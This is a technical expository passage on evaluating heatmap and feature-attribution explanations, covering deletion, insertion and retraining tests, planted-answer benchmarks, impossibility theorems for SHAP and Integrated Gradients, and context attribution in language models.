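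Suppose a photograph consists of four equal patches, and a heatmap ranks them in the order head, body, legs, grass. The model's probability for "gazelle" changes as the patches disappear:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lowest score first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image. With straight lines between the points, the deletion score is

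area = 0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) = 0.275

A map with the opposite ranking would get 0.70, which is much worse. The first map's insertion score is also 0.70. Adding the head to a black image produces the same picture as blacking out the other three patches, so the insertion curve is the second row read from right to left, and the area under it is the same.

Deletion tests whether the bright pixels are necessary for the model's output, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. In the earlier function min(a + b, 1) at a = b = 1, either feature alone gives the full output. If a map ranks a first, it looks bad on deletion because removing a changes nothing, but it looks perfect on insertion because adding a restores the full output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats removing the top features, keeping only the top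 features, and predicting changes in the output as three separate criteria, and points out that they disagree.

The areas also depend on how confident the model is. A model that starts at 0.99 will usually have a larger area under its curve than one that starts at 0.6, even if their heatmaps are equally good. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* therefore normalises the curves before comparing models.

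### Removing pixels makes strange images

A network that has never seen a photograph with grey holes may fail on one even if the holes cover nothing important. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in everyday photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

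A steep deletion curve can therefore mean that a map found the important pixels or that it chose pixels whose removal confuses the network. Filling the holes with a different colour doesn't solve this. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared several fillers and found that the ones that remove information well also push images away from the training data sooner. Using another model to paint in plausible content didn't solve the problem either. Insertion scores depended less on the filler, but for a worrying reason. The test starts from a strange image, so the map that makes it look normal again in the fewest steps scores best.

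A bad map can score well because of these weaknesses. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that beat leading methods on existing measures. A method can also optimise its maps for the score directly, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does with the insertion area minus the deletion area. A high score then shows that the optimisation worked, but readers need a different test to learn whether the map is faithful in any other sense. The paper therefore also checks how its scores change with other ways of removing pixels.

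### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove the strangeness by letting a network get used to it. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training image and every test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
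4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the heatmaps.

The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which would wrongly suggest that the ranking was good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

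On three large sets of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than chance at choosing which pixels to remove. SmoothGrad didn't help either, but two variants did far better than chance. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other uses their variance.

ROAR's other drawback, besides the training time, is that the network in step 4 isn't the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose a pneumonia model relies entirely on the hospital's metal mark. A faithful heatmap highlights the mark, so ROAR erases it from every X-ray. The new network then learns to use the lungs instead and may be just as accurate, in which case the faithful heatmap gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model is different and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They suggest removing different proportions of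 the pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the data, and the original model may not have used all of it.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a map can improve its ROAR score while losing all information about the model. In its example, an image has two random black or white pixels, and the label is the colour of the first. The model relies on the first pixel half the time and the second pixel the other half, and the heatmap correctly highlights the pixel used. When that pixel is erased, a retrained network can still reach 75% accuracy. A map that always highlights the first pixel, whatever the model does, lowers this to 50%, which is a better ROAR score.

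The shape of the erased area also matters in practice. When Song and colleagues erased half the pixels of bird photographs as random dots, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy, compared with only 28.2% when a single random rectangle of the same area was erased. The model wasn't used to choose the pixels in either case. Accuracy was lower with the rectangle because a network can't guess a missing head from the surrounding pixels the way it can guess a missing dot.

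They then blurred existing heatmaps, which can't add information about the model. Blurring improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later test designed to fix other flaws in ROAR. Blurring may still make a map more useful, because neighbouring pixels often matter together. But a better score after blurring doesn't show that one method reveals more about the network than another. The same effect may explain part of the success of the two variants above, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

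### Tasks with a planted answer

If researchers design a task so that a network can solve it in only one way, they know what a correct heatmap looks like. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses such tasks, modelled on software unit tests, because most measures can only roughly compare heatmap methods without a known answer.

A common workaround is the pointing game, which checks whether a heatmap highlights the object that a person would expect. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, argue that a network might recognise a baseball bat by the player and the glove. The pointing game would then give a low score to a heatmap that faithfully highlights the player and the glove, even though finding such shortcuts is a main reason for making heatmaps.

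Kim and colleagues' benchmark, SMERF, uses 64-by-64-pixel images with a black background. An image can contain a letter (A or B), a big box and a small box, which gives 12 combinations. They label the images by a rule, train a network on them, and test it on new images of every combination. The network's accuracy ranged from 90% to 100%, so the rule describes nearly all of its decisions.

There are seven rules. In the two simple ones, only the big box or only the letter decides the class. The five complex ones involve several objects. In one of these, the small box decides the class when the big box is present, and the letter decides it when the big box is absent. The main score is the share of the total attribution that falls on the relevant objects, and a map succeeds if this share is above 0.5.

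| Methods | Simple rules, on average | Complex rules, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution, Guided Backpropagation | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | above 0.5 | barely above 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP | above 0.5 | larger drop |

These averages hide many failures. Only one method, a version of DeepLIFT, succeeded on every combination of relevant and irrelevant objects under both simple rules. Under the complex rules, only a version of LRP did this, and for just one rule. Adding an irrelevant object to an image also drew attribution away from the relevant one, although the network's rule hadn't changed. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly everything in the image whichever rule the network had learned, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from the maps.

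The black background probably helped some methods. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT give black pixels a score of zero, so all the attribution goes to the objects, while plain gradients can give the background a nonzero score. When Kim and colleagues put photographs of baseball stadiums behind the objects, every method scored far below 0.5 on its worst combination, even under the simple rules.

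Even a planted answer depends on what "relied on" means. Under the complex rule above, the network assigns class 0 to an image with the big box and the letter A because the small box is missing. In SMERF's answer key, only the big box should be highlighted. But if somebody removes the big box, the letter A still gives class 0, and removing the letter instead doesn't change the class either. A correct occlusion map would therefore be blank, and SMERF would count it as a failure.

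SMERF is good at exposing flawed methods, since a method that fails on white boxes is hard to trust on X-rays. But success on boxes is only weak evidence that a method will work on X-rays, where the network's reasoning may be more complicated than any of the seven rules.

### Maps that stay the same

Some methods, such as LIME and SmoothGrad, use random samples. If a user runs one twice on the same model and image, any difference between the maps is sampling noise, and more samples should reduce it. Stability is clearly desirable in this case, but it is harder to judge when the input or the model also changes, because a faithful map may have to change too.

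Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, published in February, propose an Explanation Reliability Index:

reliability = 1 / (1 + drift)

Drift is the average distance between the original map and the maps produced after a small change. The change can be noise in the input, a redundant extra feature, a later checkpoint of the model, or the next moment in a time series. A drift of 0 gives a reliability of 1, and a drift of 3 gives 0.25.

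A constant map, which shows the same colours for every input, never drifts and so gets a perfect score. Sengupta and colleagues tested one. They measured usefulness by the proportion of variation (R²) that a simple model could explain using only the highest-ranked features:

| Map | Reliability over time | Usefulness (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average attribution for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
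| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.87 |

They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient. It is doubtful that reliability over time is even necessary, since the most useful map in the table was also the least stable. In their main results, random scores drifted less over time than Integrated Gradients on all three datasets (0.004 versus 0.024 on brain recordings). The index can also depend on the scale of the scores. If drift is an ordinary distance, dividing all scores by ten reduces a drift of 1 to 0.1 and raises the reliability from 0.50 to 0.91, though the picture looks the same.

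Retraining can also make scoring harder, because two models with equal accuracy may rely on different features. If one uses the metal mark and the other uses the lungs, their heatmaps should differ. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares models that perform about equally well. When two models' heatmaps rank different features highest, it checks whether each model is more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. If so, the disagreement counts in favour of the heatmap method.

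*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) also allows maps to change, but only when the prediction does. Its software divides an image into 15 to 20 patches and hides random combinations of them thousands of times. It then estimates how much hiding each patch affects the prediction and how much it affects the heatmap. The score is the rank correlation between these two sets of estimates, which is about zero for random maps.

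On handwritten digits, nearly all methods averaged above 0.6. On small colour photographs, LRP fell from 0.609 to −0.012 and Grad-CAM scored 0.052, while DeepLIFT did best with 0.351. Tan used a different network for each dataset, so the drop may come from the network as well as the images. Hiding patches also creates unnatural inputs, as the deletion test does, and Tan names this as a limitation.

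A correct map can fail this test too. A linear model has the same slopes for every input, so hiding a patch changes the prediction but not the gradient map. The two lists would then be unrelated, even though the map shows the slopes exactly.

### When the scores disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) tested methods for scoring heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They scored four heatmap methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, using one network. When they replaced the highest-scoring pixels first with the average colour, gradient times input ranked best. With random colours, SHAP ranked best. When they replaced the lowest-scoring pixels first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was among the best. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of one colour, and painting over such an area removes little that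 the network needs.

Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether the ranking of methods stayed the same from one image to the next. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. A method that ranks best on average may therefore rank lower on the image a user cares about. They present this as an illustration from one network and one dataset, not a general law.

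Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, found similar conflicts with larger photographs and networks. They compared eight methods, including RISE, which makes heatmaps from the model's outputs on randomly masked copies. In their version of ROAD, the network isn't retrained, and a noisy blend of neighbouring pixels fills the gaps. These are five of the eight, with their ranks:

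| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | ROAD (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.059 (1st) | 0.500 (7th) | 0.292 (7th) |
| LRP | 0.071 (2nd) | 0.603 (5th) | 0.199 (3rd) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.101 (4th) | 0.387 (8th) | 0.447 (8th) |
| RISE | 0.134 (6th) | 0.642 (1st) | 0.170 (2nd) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.169 (7th) | 0.616 (3rd) | 0.201 (4th) |

Somebody who wanted to promote Integrated Gradients could report only the deletion score. Much of the conflict between deletion and insertion scores comes from how scattered the maps are. Deleting scattered pixels quickly disturbs a network, but inserting them produces dots that it can't recognise. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the SmoothGrad maps, their ROAD score improved from 0.447 to 0.185, which would have put SmoothGrad third.

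For each method, they also compared insertion and deletion scores across images. After they adjusted the scores so that higher was better for both, the correlations were between −0.64 and −0.72. They infer that the two tests use opposite criteria for a good map. The images may explain part of the negative correlation, because a photograph that the network recognises with high confidence tends to have a large area under both curves, which is good for insertion and bad for deletion.

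More recent comparisons have had mixed results. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, reports moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness measure and several others. It also reports that two measures were unrelated to the rest. Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to use several different measures and to report where they disagree.

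### Matching the test to the claim

The disagreements are less troubling if each test has to support only one kind of claim:

| Claim | Suitable test | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs these pixels | deletion, with more than one filler | random regions of the same size and shape |
| These pixels are enough | insertion | the same map after blurring |
| The label can't be learned well without these pixels | ROAR | random rectangles and an edge detector |
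| The method can uncover a certain kind of rule | planted task | the same task with natural backgrounds |
| The map isn't an accident of sampling | repeated runs | a constant map, which should fail some other test |

For language models, the top-k drop belongs in the first row, while the LDS tests whether all the scores together predict the effects of removal. Measures based on removal also tend to favour methods that compute their maps by removal.

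A doctor who wants to know whether a network needed the red patch on one X-ray should test that X-ray rather than rely on a method's average score over thousands of other images. The doctor can cover the red patch, then cover other patches of the same shape elsewhere on the X-ray, and repeat this with a few different fillers. If the output falls much further for the red patch every time, the strangeness of the altered image is unlikely to explain the difference.

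## What can a heatmap not tell us, even in principle?

Experiments can show that a heatmap method fails on the models researchers tried, but the method might still work on others. A proof can cover a whole family of methods and models at once. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user who relies on scores from Integrated Gradients, SHAP and similar methods may do no better than random guessing when predicting how a model responds to a change in a feature. The proof assumes that the scores are exact, so more computation doesn't help.

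### Two models with the same score

Suppose a model has a single feature x, whose value is 3, and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs x itself. Model B's output rises to 4 at x = 2 and then falls with a slope of −1, so it is also 3 at x = 3. Both models output 0 at the baseline. Because x is the only feature, completeness assigns it the whole change in output, which is +3 in both models.

If x rises to 3.5, model A's output rises to 3.5 and model B's falls to 2.5. Suppose the output is a credit rating and x is a number the applicant can change. Someone who raises x because of the +3 will improve the rating under model A and lower it under model B.

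Two more models complete the picture:

| Model | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 3 | Score | Output at x = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: equal to x | 0 | 3 | +3 | 3.5 |
| B: climbs to 4 at x = 2, then falls | 0 | 3 | +3 | 2.5 |
| C: climbs to 3 at x = 2, then stays flat | 0 | 3 | +3 | 3 |
| D: climbs to 1 at x = 2, then falls | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

All four scores correctly measure the change from the baseline, but they don't show which way the output would move from here. More of the feature would not raise the output in B and C, although people often take a positive score to mean that it would. The model does use the feature in D, although people often take a score of zero to mean that the model ignores it.

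Replacing x with 0 and measuring the drop also gives 3 for A, B and C. An ablation score therefore has the same limitation for a user interested in small changes, although it does show what happens when x becomes 0.

### The theorem

With several features, a method has to divide the total among them, and a clever division might avoid the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues rule this out for methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity concerns models in which the features don't interact:

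f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

A method is linear if each feature in such a model gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together with completeness, this fixes every score:

score of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

All complete and linear methods therefore give the same attributions for these models, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP if they use the same baseline. A counterexample whose model has no interactions applies to all of them.

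The proof builds such counterexamples by fixing the model's behaviour near the input and then choosing the score. Suppose the user cares about values of x between 2.5 and 3.5, where the output falls from 3.5 to 2.5, as in model B. To give x a score of +10, the output at x = 0 must be 3 − 10 = −7. A straight line from −7 at x = 0 to 3.5 at x = 2.5 achieves this without changing the output in that range. Other lines would give a score of 0, −10 or any other value, so any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input.

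Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the user's question as a hypothesis test, a statistical method for deciding between two claims. The first claim is that raising x raises the output, and the second is that raising x lowers it. The user applies a rule that takes the scores and returns r, the probability of choosing the second claim. The rule's specificity is its probability of choosing the first claim when that claim is true, and its sensitivity is its probability of choosing the second when that one is true. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each on the model for which the rule does worst.

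Since A and B have the same score, the rule has to use the same r for both. It is right about A with probability 1 − r and right about B with probability r, which gives

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip also reaches 1, with 0.5 for each, and so does a user who ignores the heatmap and always gives the same answer. The theorem extends this to any two behaviours near the input, and to groups of features. For example, it covers whether a model responds at all to a watermark on an X-ray.

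The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the range the user is asking about, which is true of a black image unless the pixels in question are already nearly black. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to contain the counterexamples. Large enough neural networks with ReLUs meet this condition because they can represent any function made of straight pieces. Linear models don't, so a user who knows that a model is linear can rule out B, C and D, and work out from the +3 that the slope is 1.

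For SHAP, the proof covers the marginal version, which fills in absent features independently of the present ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but haven't proved one.

### When every score is zero

The mistake about zero scores has practical consequences. In 2021, Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the rules for which patients may join cancer trials. They concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how well the treatment improves survival. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this as an inference that the scores alone can't support. The conclusion may still be true, but researchers would have to remove a rule and recalculate the result to establish it.

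Looking at more heatmaps doesn't necessarily reveal every feature a model uses. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a model with two input features, where all the data points lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point on the ring, yet the model's output depends on it. Marginal SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values off the ring, and the researchers chose the model's outputs there so that the positive and negative contributions cancelled. A data scientist who deleted the feature because its average SHAP value was zero would be removing an input the model uses.

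### How often does this happen?

The theorem is about the worst case. It guarantees that misleading models exist, but a user might rarely meet one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate how often the sign of a score is wrong in a very simple family of models:

f(x) = axⁿ − x

Here n is a fixed whole number of at least 2, and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, under the paper's conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time.

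For example, take n = 2 and a baseline that is −0.8 half the time and 0.8 the other half. If a = 1, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output at the baseline is 0.64, so the score is −0.64. The slope is +1, so raising x raises the output even though the score is negative. With this baseline, the score and slope have opposite signs for about 31% of the models. Real networks aren't random draws from this family, but the calculation shows that failures don't require a carefully designed function.

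Bilodeau and colleagues tested heatmaps on networks trained on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and the ages of abalone, and three were sets of small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. They trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 test examples. They then checked whether heatmap scores could predict if raising a feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and if the output responded unusually strongly to that feature. To find the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs.

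SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables but failed in many cases. On the images, all five methods were comparable to guessing. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, but a user cannot know this in advance.

The image results are weaker evidence than the table results about how people use heatmaps. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested a sample of ten, while a doctor looks at a whole red patch. The effect of a single pixel on a network is often tiny and erratic, so a method could fail to predict it and still find a patch that matters. The table results don't have this problem, because each feature is a quantity that a person might want to change, such as an applicant's income.

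### Slopes and tiny changes

Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In the example, the gradients are +1 for A and −1 for B, which correctly shows what a tiny change to x would do. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether a model responds to a feature, if the change is small enough.

How small it has to be depends on the model. Add a fine ripple to model A:

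f(x) = x − 0.01 × sin(1000(x − 3))

The output never differs from x by more than 0.01, so it rises with x on any ordinary scale. But its slope at x = 3 is 1 − 10 = −9. This slope correctly predicts the effect of changing x by less than about a thousandth but not by 0.1, and the user can't tell this from the heatmap.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study what a user must know about the model to avoid this problem. They start with all the models the user considers possible, keep those that match the known output at the given input, and then keep only those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step can rule out some pattern of outputs on other inputs. Otherwise, the user has learned nothing certain about how the model behaves elsewhere.

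| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one with a limit on its slopes | a function with limits on its slopes and on how fast they change |
| SHAP, marginal version | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree up to a fixed depth |

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and its depth is the largest number of tests allowed in a row. SHAP remains uninformative even if the user knows that the features don't interact and that each has its own tree of unlimited depth. SHAP calculates each feature's contribution exactly in such models, but the contribution at one value of a feature doesn't constrain the contribution at the next if the function can jump in between.

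Günther and colleagues also prove that, for these unrestricted models, any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one. A model can behave as each explanation requires within a tiny region and do anything outside those regions. So we can't be certain from a thousand gradient maps what a network will do on the next image.

Certainty is a strict standard, and weaker conclusions may still be reasonable. Training doesn't pick models at random from all possible functions, and a user who sees a thousand similar maps may reasonably expect the next one to be similar too. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future work. They also limit their results to tabular data and accept that explanations can be useful hints for exploring data or finding bugs. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend supplying information about the model's complexity along with the explanation.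 A bank could do this by using a shallow tree and publishing its depth, but nobody has an equally simple number for a large neural network.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. To find out whether a model responds to a feature within some range, a user can try n random values in that range and check whether the output ever changes. If the model ignores the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of noticing as

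sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the width of the range and L is the greatest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each try succeeds with a probability of 0.4, and five tries detect the response 92% of the time.

The number of runs needed rises steeply if several features may act together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the probability per try falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching a sensitivity of 90% then takes roughly 20,000 runs of the model. For twenty pixels, it would take about 200 million. These estimates also depend on the response peaking well inside the range. If it peaks in a corner, with every pixel at the end of its range, ten pixels would take about a thousand times more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no other method of querying could do much better without using more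 information about the model.

A narrower question takes much less computation to answer. If a hospital only wants to know whether its model's diagnoses change when a technician paints over the watermark, it needs one extra run per X-ray. The answer applies only to that way of removing the watermark, not to every possible change in the ten pixels. A heatmap can help decide which such questions to ask first, since a wrong suggestion wastes only one run of the model.

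### Features that carry the same information

The results so far concern a single trained model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026) proves a different limit, which appears when developers train the same kind of model more than once.

Two features, a and b, may always be equal in the data, such as a length recorded in both centimetres and inches and then rescaled to match. The models 3a + b and a + 3b then give the same output for every example, so no measure of accuracy can distinguish them. But a faithful heatmap ranks a higher for the first model and b higher for the second. The developers may get one model or the other depending on the random numbers used in training.

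Caraker and colleagues consider rankings of features by their overall importance, for example by their average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. They define three properties that a user might want:

- **Faithful:** if one feature has a higher score than another in a model, it ranks higher for that model.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair ahead of the other, without ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that add up.

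No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce two models that score a pair of features, a and b, in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say a above b. A stable ranking then places a above b for both models. But one of the models scores b higher, so a faithful ranking has to place b above a for that model, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The full project contains 305 theorems and lemmas. The main theorem assumes only that models with opposite orders exist. Others rely on up to 16 further axioms, including one that makes a feature's score proportional to how often a tree-based model uses it. When the researchers measured the ratio between the two, it varied by 35% to 66%, so numerical predictions based on this axiom are only rough. While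 writing the proofs in Lean, they also found two contradictions in their original axioms that they had missed when checking by hand.

The computer check guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but whether the assumption holds depends on the data and the training procedure. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 retrained tree-based models, the order of these two measurements had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. But in a set of loan records, three pairs of features with correlations from 0.50 to 0.86 kept their order. For the order to flip, the features have to be similarly useful to the model as well as correlated.

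Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. They call this figure a lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. But a dataset counts if even one pair passes the threshold, so a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has hundreds of chances to count by luck. The true proportion could therefore be higher or lower.

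Such flips could affect what a bank tells its customers. In a simulated loan system with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason given for rejection would have depended on which of 25 models the bank used for 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants. Each reason could be faithful to its model, but an applicant could not safely assume that it would still apply after the bank retrained the model.

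### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness by allowing ties. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different random seeds and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values. Two interchangeable features then get nearly the same average. Because the averages are almost never exactly equal, the user also needs a test for when to report a tie:

Z = |average difference between the two scores| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

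If Z is below 1.96, the user reports a tie. With more models, the test can separate features whose importance differs only slightly.

Averaging M models takes M times as much training as the original model. Caraker and colleagues suggest using at least 25 models, which brought the flip rate below 1% on artificial data. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, the flip rate was still 30% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the researchers had only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 used the same models and had to be identical. By their own formula, a flip rate of 5% requires about 120 models. Training that many may be feasible for a small table of data, but hardly for a large language model.

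The average also shows only which features this kind of model tends to rely on, while an applicant who was refused a loan wants to know about the one model that made the decision. Caraker and colleagues accept this and advise developers who are debugging a particular model to look at its own scores, but warn that the order may change after retraining. Another option is to report one total for a group of correlated features, which is usually more stable than the scores within it. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information, so a score for a patch is likely to change less after retraining than a ranking of the pixels inside it.

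Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the earlier theorem as a proof that the two properties can't coexist. The theorem also holds when developers train only one model and no two features are correlated.

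## Did the answer come from the prompt or from training?

A language model can take a fact from a passage in the prompt or from in-weight knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can use without finding it in the prompt. Often both are available. Suppose a prompt contains an astronomy page that gives the moon's diameter and a page about tides that doesn't. Two models answer "3,475 kilometers", but only the second learned the figure in training:

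| | Model that never learned the figure | Model that learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer with both pages | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability without the astronomy page | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Probability without the tides page | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Score of the astronomy page (fall in log-probability) | 2.94 | 0.01 |
| Score of the tides page | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both pages are blank on the second model's heatmap. A blank passage may therefore be irrelevant, or it may support the answer but contain only information the model already had.

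Redundant evidence within a prompt causes the same problem, but the remedies for that don't work here. When two sentences in the prompt state the same fact, ContextCite removes both in some trials, but it can't remove the copy in the model's weights. Testing the astronomy page alone doesn't help either, because the second model already gives the answer with an empty prompt.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient alone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research systematically misses such causes because it relies on David Lewis's counterfactual definition. Under this definition, an event depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. Lewis held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. A score of zero therefore shows that the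 answer didn't depend on the astronomy page, but the model may still have used the figure from that page.

### Is a low score a mistake?

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller distinguish the effect of a passage's text from the role of the knowledge it carries. Their example is a page of documentation stating that the command df.append() works in version 1.x of pandas, a software library for handling data. If the model already knows this, the page gets a low score, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would throw away the evidence a person needs to check the answer.

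Cohen-Wang and colleagues had described this behaviour of ContextCite as unintuitive but consistent with what the method measures. They want context attribution to point to no part of the prompt if a model answers from what it learned in pretraining.

A low removal score for a supporting passage is correct if the question is what removing the passage would do. Trinh and colleagues want such a passage to score high whether the model takes the knowledge from the passage or from its weights. But a passage could meet that standard without having affected the answer, which makes it close to corroborative attribution. A lawyer who wants to verify an answer needs the supporting passage, even if the heatmap leaves it blank. A developer who wants to know whether deleting a document would change the answer needs the removal score.

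### Prompts that mix learned and new passages

To control what the models had learned, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They built prompts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents they had left out, all chosen for relevance to the question. GPT-4o rewrote the six passages, in shuffled order, as one continuous text.

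They scored the passages with four methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly splits the prompt in half and keeps the highest-scoring parts, considering both what a part does alone and what happens without it. TokenShapley compares the model's internal activity on the response with its activity on the prompt.

First they tested whether the top k passages were sufficient and necessary for a correct answer, using the models from before fine-tuning:

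sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no passages, 60% with all six, 50% with only the top passage and 45% with only the other five. The six passages together add 20 points. Sufficiency is the share of that gain the model gets from the top passage alone, 10/20 = 0.5. Necessity is the share it loses when the top passage is removed, 15/20 = 0.75. The combined score, called BCS, is the square root of their product, about 0.61. TracLLM had the best BCS in seven of nine comparisons.

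They then compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, is 1 for identical rankings and gives the most weight to the top places. Scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. With the settings they used, two random orders of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so the lowest results are hardly better than chance. TracLLM's rankings were among the least consistent, despite its high BCS. APS combines BCS and ranking agreement by taking their harmonic mean.

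This shows that a heatmap can change a great deal when the prompt stays the same and the model learns something, but the new knowledge may not have caused the whole change. Trinh and colleagues don't report how much the rankings would change after fine-tuning on unrelated text, or between two runs of the same method on one model.

Finally, they tested whether the scores could separate learned passages from new ones. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they counted a passage as new if it received at least a sixth of the total positive score, and as learned otherwise. For the other two methods, the rule also depended on how well the model could reproduce the response without any passages. With three passages of each kind, guessing is right half the time. The best result was 0.52, and other cutoffs did no better.

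This test is nearly impossible for a method that works by removing text. It includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages, so the model needed neither the learned passages nor the new ones. All six passages can therefore have scores close to zero, in an order determined by noise. This may also be why some of the rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed so little. The labels record whether a passage was in the fine-tuning data, not whether the model answered from memory.

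### Does fine-tuning resemble pretraining?

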